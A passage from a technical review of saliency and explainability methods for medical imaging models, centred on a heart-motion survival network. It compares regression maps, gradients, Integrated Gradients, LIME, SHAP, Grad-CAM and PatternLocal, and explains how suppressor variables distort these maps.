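However, these results depend on a good model. In the worked example, the suppressor (channel 2) has a slope of zero because its weight of 2 cancels exactly the right amount of noise. If training had instead given both channels a weight of 1, the covariance of channel 2 with the score would be $-0.30 + 0.15 = -0.15$. Dividing by channel 2's small variance would give a slope of −1.0, compared with 0.91 for channel 1. On a map that ignores sign, the suppressor would then be the brightest channel, even though the score would still have a correlation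 of 0.89 with the correct answer, higher than that of channel 1 alone. Standardizing would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the suppressor would still have a correlation of −0.23 with the score, compared with 0.98 for channel 1.

Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a model's output will show up in its pattern, and advise judging the output and pattern together. The heart-motion network has a corrected C of 0.75, and its training included several measures that keep the weights from fitting the training data as closely as they could. Any model would make some of the same errors, since survival depends on more than the motion of one ventricle. Still, the network's score may contain enough noise to leave some suppressors in the pattern.

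There is also a limit to how much a good model can add to such a map. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the covariances with the score are proportional to the covariances with the outcome. In the example, the covariances with the correct answer (coded as 1 and −1) are 1.5 and 0, which are proportional to the 2.67 and 0 for the score. The model predicts better than any single channel, but researchers could have computed its activation pattern without training it. The proportionality is not exact for the heart-motion network, which is nonlinear and uses a different loss. Researchers could measure the difference by fitting a separate Cox model to survival at each vertex and comparing the resulting map with the saliency map. If the two maps were nearly identical, the saliency map would mainly show which motion is associated with early death and would reveal little about the network.

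### What the choices in the heart map cost

Bello and colleagues used raw slopes, which tend to be steeper at vertices where motion varies little between patients. If two parts of the wall are equally informative about risk, but motion varies between patients by 3 mm at one and 0.3 mm at the other, the slope at the second is ten times as steep. The map's colour scale spans only a factor of 20, so some of its contrast may reflect how far different parts of the ventricle normally travel. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of motion at that vertex would remove this effect.

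Random measurement error in the motion also distorts the map. It increases the variance in the slope's denominator but not the covariance in its numerator, so it flattens the slope, as it does for the noisy copy in the table. Software outlines the thin wall of the right ventricle less accurately than the cavity. The map will tend to understate the association wherever the tracking is poorest.

Dropping the minus signs hides whether high risk goes with weak or strong motion in a region. For a doctor these could be quite different findings, such as a wall that has stopped contracting and a wall that the pressure pushes too far. Dropping the signs also makes pure noise look like a positive result. In a sample of 302 patients, a vertex with no real association would still have an absolute correlation of about 0.05 on average. On a signed map, such noise would at least show up as a mixture of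 positive and negative values.

Averaging the distances over the heartbeat removes the direction and timing of the motion, which the network had. Suppose the heart wall at one vertex moves 6 mm at the same moments in two patients, but inwards in one and outwards in the other. The network receives opposite numbers and may give the patients very different scores, but the regression receives the same average for both, so it cannot connect the difference in scores to that vertex. The same happens if the wall moves early in the beat in one patient and late in the other. The direction or timing of a vertex's motion can therefore affect the network's score even when the vertex looks unimportant on the map.

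Neighbouring vertices move together, and a failing ventricle may move less almost everywhere, so the association at each vertex partly reflects those of its neighbours and of the heart as a whole. Haufe and colleagues discuss the same problem for brain processes that occur together. They consider the resulting maps valid, because the associations are real, but note that such maps cannot separate one process from another. Similarly, two distant bright regions on the heart map may both reflect overall weakness of the ventricle rather than separate contributions.

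The regressions also include no other patient characteristics. Larger people have larger hearts, whose walls travel further, and older people are more likely to die. Body size or age could therefore produce an association between motion and risk that is unrelated to how well the ventricle works. Age may matter less than expected, since it correlated at most weakly with the latent code in the group's 2019 extension of the network, but this doesn't remove the need for an adjusted map.

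Finally, the map has no test of significance. With 202 vertices and the usual 5% threshold, about ten would pass by chance even if motion were not associated with the score at any vertex. Since neighbouring vertices move together, these false positives would probably form smooth patches, which look more like anatomy than scattered dots do.

### How to repair it

Some of these problems have simple solutions. One is to swap the two sides of the regression and ask how much more or less a vertex moves in patients whose score is one point higher. The slope becomes

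$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m_v, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

The variance of the score is the same at every vertex, so the result is exactly the activation pattern, in units a cardiologist can interpret. Keeping the sign has no disadvantage.

Standardizing both variables gives a correlation, which is the same whichever variable is regressed on the other. Neither correlation nor covariance is always better. In the 2013 simulation, correlation matched the true layout less well than covariance did (0.87, against at least 0.96), because the distractor added variance in the upper left corner and made the signal there look weak. Raw slopes would make it look even weaker, because they divide by the variance rather than its square root. But a large disturbance only slightly associated with the outcome can dominate a covariance map, and Haufe and colleagues recommend correlation in that situation.

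The more elaborate repairs come from mass-univariate analysis, in which researchers fit the same regression at every point of an organ and then correct for the number of tests. *Three-dimensional cardiovascular imaging-genetics* (Biffi, de Marvao and colleagues, 2017) adapted this approach from brain imaging to the heart. The team measured left ventricular wall thickness at 49,876 vertices in 1,124 healthy volunteers and looked for associations with six genetic variants, adjusting for age, sex, body surface area and blood pressure. Their maps show signed, standardized slopes, with contours around the significant areas. Six members of the team later worked on the heart-motion model.

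To decide what is significant, they used threshold-free cluster enhancement, which gives a vertex credit for support from its neighbours. Let $h_p$ be the test statistic at vertex $p$, meaning its slope divided by the slope's standard error. For every height $h$ up to $h_p$, the method finds the connected area $e(h)$ around the vertex in which the statistic is at least $h$, and adds up

$$\mathrm{TFCE}(p) = \int_0^{h_p} e(h)^{0.5}\, h^2\, dh$$

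A vertex with a statistic of 3 scores 90 in a uniform patch of 100 square millimetres, but only 9 if it is isolated and has an area of 1 square millimetre. After accounting for the other variables, the researchers shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a score as high. They then applied a correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the vertices they marked.

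Four of the six variants were significantly associated with wall thickness somewhere in the ventricle, but none with the ventricle's total mass, the conventional measure. In tests on simulated signals, cluster enhancement raised sensitivity by up to 50%. False discoveries mostly stayed below 5%, except with widespread signals in samples of more than 1,600 people, where the marked area extended beyond the true one. The borders of a significant region are therefore approximate. Biffi and colleagues state that the approach doesn't establish causes.

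Shuffling the finished risk scores tests only whether the score is related to the motion of the heart. The network computes the score from that motion, so the two will be associated almost whatever the network has learned. Even a network trained on randomly shuffled survival times would produce a map with significant regions. To find out whether the map reflects survival, researchers would have to repeatedly shuffle the survival data, retrain the network and draw a new map. The original project needed 131 hours of computing for the final network and 100 bootstrap repetitions, or about 1.3 hours per network. A thousand retrainings on the same machine would take nearly eight weeks.

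Bootstrap intervals would take much less computation. Bello and colleagues had already trained 100 networks on resampled patients to correct their accuracy figure, and they could have made a map from each network with 202 quick regressions. The spread of the 100 slopes at each vertex would have shown which bright regions appear consistently and which depend on a few patients or on randomness in training.

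Other studies already use parts of this approach. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* correlated each measure of brain structure with a model's risk score, kept the signs of the correlations, and reported the fraction of subsamples in which each result was significant. It also used permutation importance to find features with information that the others lacked, which an association map cannot do. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* correlated 317 body measurements with a model's predictions for held-out people and corrected for multiple testing. Held-out predictions would be particularly useful for the heart-motion model, because its scores partly reflect memorized patients.

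Another option is to analyze the latent code. The last step of the heart-motion network is linear, so the theorem about activation patterns applies to it exactly. *A deep joint-learning proteomics model for diagnosis of six conditions* analyzes the code of a network that diagnoses conditions associated with dementia from protein measurements, ranking the numbers in the code by their covariance with the predicted probabilities. For the heart-motion model, this would show which of the 13 numbers vary with risk, but not what motion each number represents.

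### A heart map made from weights

*Towards prediction of morphological heart age from computed tomography angiography* (Öfverstedt, Lundström and colleagues, 2025) maps the ageing heart using linear models trained to predict age from heart scans of 721 women and 666 men between 50 and 64. The researchers aligned all the scans of each sex to a template and divided the template into almost 15,000 small regions, each described by its tissue density, its local volume and the variability of both. They standardized these roughly 60,000 features and combined them into 550 principal components, which are weighted sums that capture the main differences between people. The models' average error was about 2.75 years.

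To make the map, they projected the model's weights back onto the anatomy. If $w_k(j)$ is the weight of feature $j$ in component $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the weight of that component in the age model, the value on the map is

$$S(j) = \sum_k w_k(j)\,\beta_k$$

before rescaling. Writing out the prediction shows what this means. Each component is a sum over features, $\sum_j w_k(j) z_j$, where $z_j$ is the standardized feature. The predicted age, apart from a constant and the choice of units, is therefore

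$$\sum_k \beta_k \sum_j w_k(j)\, z_j = \sum_j S(j)\, z_j$$

$S(j)$ is how much the prediction changes when feature $j$ alone rises by one standard deviation. The researchers clipped values at one standard deviation from the average, so changes beyond that have no effect. This heart-age map shows how strongly the model uses each feature and whether an increase in it raises or lowers the predicted age. It can also highlight suppressors, which are features that help the model cancel noise in other features but may not change with age themselves, so it is risky to read it as a map of how the heart ages.

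Öfverstedt and colleagues do describe its contents as associations with age. They also report simple correlations between age and the volumes of the heart's main parts, which allow a rough check:

| Volume | Sign on the heart-age map | Correlation with age, women | Correlation with age, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | Positive | 0.229 | 0.160 |
| Left atrium | Positive in women, none in men | 0.259 | 0.018 |
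| Right atrium | Positive | 0.103 | −0.025 |
| Heart muscle | Mostly negative | 0.010 | −0.133 |

The map and the correlations agree for the aorta and the left atrium. They disagree for the right atrium in men and the heart muscle in women, where the map is clearly positive or negative but the correlation is close to zero. A model that used these volumes to correct for overall heart size would produce this kind of mismatch. The comparison can't prove that the model does this, because the map shows the local volume of small regions and the correlations use whole chambers. The researchers report that their main findings agree with an earlier analysis of the same scans, which correlated each region with age separately.

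The principal components may help explain the agreement. Cancelling noise often depends on small differences between features, and limiting the model to 550 components removes many of those differences. When the researchers left out this step, the map kept its overall shape but had many more specks of the opposite sign, much like the intricate weight maps in the 2013 simulation.

They also trained models to predict left ventricular volume, where the right answer is known. The map marked local volume inside the left ventricle most strongly, as it should. It also gave positive weight to the density of fatty tissue and negative weight to the density of the chambers and the aorta, though none of these is part of the volume being predicted. These weights may come from features that vary together or from corrections for differences between scans, and the map doesn't separate the two.

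With a linear model, researchers can draw both the weight map and the covariance map, since multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives each feature's covariance with the prediction. A region with a large weight but no covariance with the prediction is a suppressor. If a region has a large covariance but no weight, the model doesn't use it, because other regions supply the same information. The heart-motion network has no single set of weights to project back onto the ventricle, since the effect of an input can differ from patient to patient. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its inputs or calculate how its score responds to them.

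## How do saliency methods that probe the model work?

Most saliency methods use the network and a single patient, whereas a regression map uses the scores of many patients and doesn't need the network. Some saliency methods calculate how the score responds to a small change in each input. Others replace part of the input and run the network again. Both produce a local map, so two patients with the same score can have quite different maps. Researchers who want one map for the whole model usually average the local ones.

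Bello and colleagues drew no maps of this kind for 4Dsurvival, but they described the network in enough detail to work out what each method would compute for one patient's heart.

### Gradients

The simplest method takes the derivative of the score with respect to every input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to photographs. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any one image $\mathbf{x}_0$ a linear function approximates it:

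$$S(\mathbf{x}) \approx S(\mathbf{x}_0) + \sum_j g_j\,(x_j - x_{0j}), \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{\mathbf{x}_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of each $g_j$. A pixel is bright if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. Colour photographs have three numbers per pixel, so the map shows the largest of the three absolute derivatives.

For one patient's heart, the gradient consists of 11,514 derivatives, 57 per vertex. Each derivative is the change in log hazard per millimetre of motion along one axis at one time point. The gradient therefore keeps the direction and timing that the regression map averages away, and calculating it doesn't use other patients' hearts. Taking the largest of the 57 derivatives at each vertex would give one colour per vertex.

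The gradient's weakness is that it describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Something similar could happen in a patient whose septum barely moves. If the score has already levelled off, a millimetre more or less of movement doesn't change it, so the septum stays dark on the map even though it is the reason for the high score.

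### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the patient with a reference input called the baseline, $\mathbf{x}'$. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\mathbf{x}' + t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

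In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 attributes the full output of 1 to the input. In general, the values for all inputs add up to $S(\mathbf{x}) - S(\mathbf{x}')$, a property called completeness. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects. That advice doesn't apply to 4Dsurvival, because only differences between Cox scores are meaningful. The obvious mesh baseline, zero displacement everywhere, represents a heart that has stopped beating. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that, for images, a zero baseline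 gives almost no importance to inputs close to zero, because the formula multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. A part of the heart wall that has stopped moving would likewise get almost no importance, even though it may be what puts the patient at risk.

The average patient makes a better baseline. The values then add up to the logarithm of the patient's hazard relative to that average. If a patient's score is 0.7 above the average patient's, which means about twice the hazard, the map gives each of the 202 vertices a positive or negative share of that 0.7.

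The straight line is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states that curved paths satisfy the same mathematical requirements, except possibly symmetry, which requires that two inputs with the same role and the same values get the same importance. The 2017 paper argued that symmetry singles out the straight line, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite later counterexamples to its uniqueness claims and give other sets of requirements that do single out the straight line.

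### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods need no derivatives. In occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used on photographs, researchers cover part of the image and watch the output. If $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}$ is the input with region $R$ replaced, the importance of the region is

$$\Delta_R = S(\mathbf{x}) - S(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R})$$

On the heart mesh, the replacement could be the average patient's motion at the same vertices. Replacing any one vertex would probably change the score very little, because its neighbours contain nearly the same information and training discouraged the network from relying on any single vertex. Replacing larger patches would work better, but the map would then depend on the patch size.

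LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces many regions at once. For the heart, a researcher might divide the ventricle into 20 patches and make 1,000 altered copies of one patient, each with a random selection of patches set to the average patient's motion. The network scores every copy. LIME then fits a linear model to these scores, with more weight on copies that resemble the real patient:

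$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\; \sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\big(S(\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}}) - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is a list with a one for each patch kept and a zero for each patch replaced, $\mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}}$ is the altered heart, $\pi$ is the weight, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. The coefficient $v_j$ is the importance of patch $j$.

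LIME also fits a regression, but across altered copies of one heart. In real patients, neighbouring patches move together, so each slope on the regression map partly reflects the neighbouring patches. LIME removes that overlap by switching the patches on and off independently, but most of the resulting copies show hearts that no patient has.

SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. It begins with every patch at its reference value and restores the patient's own patches one by one. A patch's importance is the change in the score when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order:

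$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all groups $S$ of patches that leave out $j$, $d$ is the number of patches, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the patches in $S$ have the patient's values. Twenty patches form about a million groups, and 202 separate vertices would form about $6 \times 10^{60}$, so software estimates the Shapley values from a sample of groups. One common estimator, KernelSHAP, is the LIME regression with different weights and no penalty, as Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) note in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

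All these methods can be right about the same patient and still disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two numbers that measure how abnormally two parts of the heart wall move. The baseline is 0 for both, and the patient has values of 1 and 3, so the score is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, and the other rows follow from the definitions:

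| Method | Wall 1 (value 1) | Wall 2 (value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME (equal weights, a constant term, no penalty) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A small change in wall 2 does not affect the score, so the gradient for wall 2 is zero. Returning either wall to normal would lower the score to 0, so occlusion gives each wall the full point. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values "somewhat subjective". A study that reports only one of these maps should at least state which change to the input the map describes.

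### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

Networks that work directly from scans are often convolutional, meaning that their layers preserve the layout of the image. Each unit in such a layer produces a small image, called a feature map, that shows where in the scan the unit found its pattern. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), combines the feature maps $A_k$ of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the score over its $H \times W$ cells:

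$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Software then enlarges the coarse result and lays it over the scan. Bright areas contain patterns that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps closely resemble occlusion maps but take far less computing. Grad-CAM doesn't work on 4Dsurvival because every unit in the model's first layer combines inputs from the whole ventricle and there are no feature maps to add up.

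In many image networks, the last convolutional layer leads straight to the output. The network averages each feature map to a single number (average pooling) and takes a weighted sum of the averages:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \bigg(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\bigg) + b$$

The class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applies the same weights cell by cell, $M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$. Adding up all the cells and swapping the order of the two sums gives

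$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v) = HW\,(S - b)$$

so the map's total is a fixed multiple of the score minus its constant $b$, the bias. In the chest X-ray network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the feature maps are 10 by 10, and the multiple is 100. Grad-CAM is nearly the same map for these networks. The gradient of the score is $w_k/HW$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM equals the class activation map divided by $HW$, with negative values set to zero.

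The heatmap and the score are sums of the same numbers, so a doctor who trusts a high score more because the heatmap is intense counts the same evidence twice. The heatmap does show where the evidence is, which the score does not, as Chapagai and colleagues point out, since moving the evidence around the image leaves the score unchanged.

Setting negative values to zero also hides their effect on the score. If one patient's map has four cells worth 6, 1, −2 and −1, their average is 1, so the score is 1 above the bias. A second patient with cells worth 6, 1, 0 and 0 has a score 1.75 above the bias, but the two Grad-CAM pictures are identical.

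### Randomizing the weights

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. Maps often resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image, and on a medical scan these are the outlines of the organs. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the layers, and redrew the map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change.

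If the map hardly changes when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, it mostly reflects the image and the network's architecture, and can't show what the network learned. However, even a random network may respond strongly to sharp edges, and an accurate map of that network would then show edges too.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. A map that marked the least influential pixels instead of the most influential would also pass, because randomizing the weights would change it just as much. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks in Chapagai and colleagues' study passed. This rules out the worst failure, a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but doesn't establish that the maps mark the right places.

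Nobody has run this test on the heart-motion regression map, although the saved network makes it easy to randomize the weights, score the 302 patients again and repeat the 202 regressions. The map might well keep some of its shape, because hearts that move less tend to do so almost everywhere, and even a random combination of displacements may therefore vary with overall motion. The map also drops the signs, so it doesn't show whether the score rises or falls with that motion.

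### Deletion tests

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the inputs that change the model's output when altered. To test it, researchers usually rank the pixels by the importance the map assigns them, then replace them with random values a few at a time, starting with the most important. They measure the model's score after each step and compare maps by how fast it falls.

But the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may then drop simply because the input is strange. They report that every such test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad map from a bad model or from a side effect of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

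The heart network is a partial exception because its training set 71% of the inputs to zero at random, so its training data included many scattered zeros. But training zeroed individual numbers rather than whole vertices. If each number was zeroed independently, the chance that all 57 numbers for a given vertex were zero in the same training step is about three in a billion. Freezing a whole vertex while its neighbours move would therefore be almost as unlike this network's training data as a black square on a scan is unlike another network's.

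Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. The retrained model can then use whatever information is left. If it performs just as well with the septum deleted, it may be using the outer wall instead, so this doesn't show that the original model ignored the septum.

### Most of these methods mark suppressor variables

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the popular methods do with a suppressor variable. The outcome $y$ is −1 or 1, and there are two features:

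$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the outcome, but $x_2$ helps to cancel its noise. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

so the suppressor gets a weight whenever the noise is correlated. (The two-channel example is a special case, with weights of 1 and 2.)

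For a linear model, most methods give nearly the same result. The gradient is the weight, and LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the weight when it samples around the patient. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the standard version of SHAP all give the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. A feature with a nonzero weight therefore gets nonzero importance, except in patients whose value equals the reference value. (The paper prints a different formula for Integrated Gradients, with squared terms, but its conclusion is the same.)

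The table uses one of the paper's settings, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5:

| Measure of importance | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion or SHAP (both features at 1, reference 0) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error after deleting the feature | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling it between patients | 1.91 | 0.51 |
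| Activation pattern (covariance with the score) | 0.91 | 0 |

In the deletion row, removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a map scores better on the deletion tests described above if it marks the suppressor. Those tests therefore can't show whether marking it was a mistake. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between features still gives the suppressor importance, and the amount then depends partly on the value of the other feature. The activation pattern and the FIRM measure, which both use the data as well as the model, give the suppressor exactly zero importance.

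In the earlier benchmark by Wilming and colleagues, a distractor overlaps the signal in one corner of the image and appears alone in another. The researchers measured how well each map separated pixels related to the outcome from unrelated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. Several methods assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

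In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues restate these results as a general criticism. They argue that no method that examines only the model can recognize a suppressor, because the same weights mean different things in different data. If the two features were independent, a weight on the second would show that it adds information. They conclude that such methods are unreliable for checking models, discovering new associations or choosing what to treat.

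### Should a map of use mark suppressors?

A natural defense of these methods is that the model uses the suppressor, so a map of what the model uses should include it. Sundararajan and colleagues formally require that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature gets nonzero importance.

No algorithm can satisfy both this requirement and the statistical association property, under which only features associated with the outcome count as important. When a patient differs from the baseline only in the suppressor, the score differs, so the suppressor must receive some importance under this requirement. Under the statistical association property it must receive none, because it isn't associated with the outcome. The choice between the two therefore has to depend on what the map is for.

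The reply is right for developers. A developer who wants to drop unused measurements needs to know that the model will get worse without the suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues concede that this developer wants the features the model uses. The same applies to anyone who maintains a model, because a change in how the tracking software handles a vertex will change patients' scores even if that vertex serves only to cancel tracking errors.

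It is less convincing for a regulator who is checking for bias. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so a map of the inputs the model uses will mark sex as important. If a regulator took this as evidence of discrimination and had sex removed from the inputs, the model would become biased, because the sex with the higher normal level would then get higher risk scores for no medical reason. To check for bias, the regulator should compare the risk scores of the two sexes directly.

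If a saliency map marks healthy tissue, a doctor with one scan and one heatmap can't tell whether the model is relying on a shortcut or correcting for noise. A developer can check this in advance using the training data, where a shortcut is associated with the diagnosis and a suppressor, a feature the model uses to correct for noise, is not.

The reply fails for research on causes or treatments, because a feature with no association with the outcome is a poor place to look for a cause, however much the model depends on it. An association map is a better starting point, though it will also include features that are only consequences of the disease.

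Haufe and colleagues are therefore right about most of the uses that doctors and scientists have in mind, but "important" has two legitimate meanings. The error is to describe a map of one kind of importance as a map of the other.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a LIME map of one patient, or any other local linear approximation of the model, with weights $\mathbf{w}$. It then applies this approximation to real patients from the training data, which gives each of them an approximate score $\tilde{y} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$. Finally it measures how each feature varies with that score among patients similar to the one in question:

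$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The subscript $\pi$ means that similar patients get more weight, and $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when there are few similar patients. Apart from $\lambda$, this is an activation pattern for one patient's neighbourhood. The researchers use the approximate score instead of the true outcome because a map based on the true outcome would explain the task rather than the model.

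The size of the neighbourhood is hard to choose. In a small example with three features, the paper proves that a suppressor gets a weight of exactly zero, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole population, so it holds only for a very wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the features vary almost independently, and the formula returns roughly the LIME weights, including a nonzero weight for the suppressor.

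The first benchmark used artificial images whose class depended on small block shapes against a noisy background. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, PatternLocal located them better than every other method. When the shapes also moved and rotated against smooth, correlated noise, PatternLocal still beat the other explanation methods, but two edge detectors, which don't use the model, did as well or better. A map can therefore score well on this benchmark by finding the shapes, whether or not it reflects how the model found them.

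The second benchmark, which is closer to medicine, used brain MRI slices with artificial lesions and a network that told compact lesions from irregular ones with over 90% accuracy. The table gives the distance between the map and the true lesions (lower is better) and the share of the map's importance that fell inside the lesions. The researchers measured both for the whole map and for only the areas with more than 0.9 of the maximum importance.

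| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, top areas | Share in lesions, whole map | Share in lesions, top areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 3% | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 3% | 2% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 7% | 20% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 11% | 46% |
| Edge detector (Sobel) | 0.137 | 0.276 | 5% | 0% |

PatternLocal clearly improves on LIME once the weaker areas of the map are removed, and its top areas are the closest to the lesions. When the whole map is scored, it does worse than the gradient methods and even the edge detector. Integrated Gradients places far more of its top importance inside the lesions on average than PatternLocal does, but its results vary enormously from slice to slice. The paper's summary that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" overstates its results on this benchmark.

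The team also tuned each method that had adjustable settings, including the width of PatternLocal's neighbourhood, by comparing its maps with the true lesions in a separate set of images. A hospital can't do this when nobody knows what the correct map is. 4Dsurvival's aligned meshes would suit PatternLocal well, because it needs each feature to mean the same thing in every patient. But there are only 302 patients, few of them will resemble any given one, and there is no true map for choosing the settings.

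## Do saliency maps point to the disease?

Most tests of whether saliency maps locate disease use chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans, because radiologists can outline a tumour, a collapsed lung or a patch of pneumonia, and researchers can compare the map with that outline. Radiologists cannot outline pulmonary hypertension on a heart mesh, because the blockage is in the lungs and the weakness may be spread over the whole ventricle.

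### How researchers score localization

The simplest score, the pointing game, uses only the brightest point of the map. If that point is inside the outline, the map scores a hit, and the hit rate is the share of lesions hit. A map whose brightest point is in the tumour scores a hit even if most of its colour is elsewhere.

A stricter score measures overlap. Researchers choose a brightness threshold and treat everything above it as marked. They then divide the area shared by the marked region and the lesion outline by the total area the two cover. If a marked region of 8 cm² contains all of a 2 cm² lesion, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. Blurry maps therefore score poorly even when they are centred on the lesion.

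Another option is to add up all the saliency and calculate the share that falls inside the outline. This needs no threshold, but a share means little without the size of the lesion. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for size with a measure called the energy lift. If $E$ is the lesion's share of the saliency and $\pi$ is its share of the breast's area, the lift is

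$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}$$

The fraction compares the saliency per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast. Suppose a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, the median in Jaheen's data, and receives 5% of the saliency. The numerator is 0.05/0.013 = 3.85 and the denominator is 0.95/0.987 = 0.96, so the lesion gets about four times as much saliency per pixel as the background. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the lift is 2 bits. If the lesion covered 10% of the breast and still received 5% of the saliency, it would get less than half as much per pixel as the background, a lift of −1.1 bits. A map that spreads saliency evenly over the breast has a lift of 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion.

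A randomly placed peak can also score a hit. Jaheen counts peaks up to 5 mm outside the lesion as hits, which matters for small lesions. For a round lesion covering 1.3% of a 180 cm² breast, this margin raises the chance of a random hit from 1.3% to 3.2%.

### Tests on chest X-rays

Lesions are also more common in some places than in others, so a map can score above this chance level just by marking the usual places. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* by testing eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some with outlines of a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863, some with boxes around pneumonia.

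To score a map, the researchers marked its pixels in order of importance. At each step, precision is the share of marked pixels that are inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that has been marked. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, the researchers averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one picture and used it for every patient. They also trained networks directly on the outlines or boxes.

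| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

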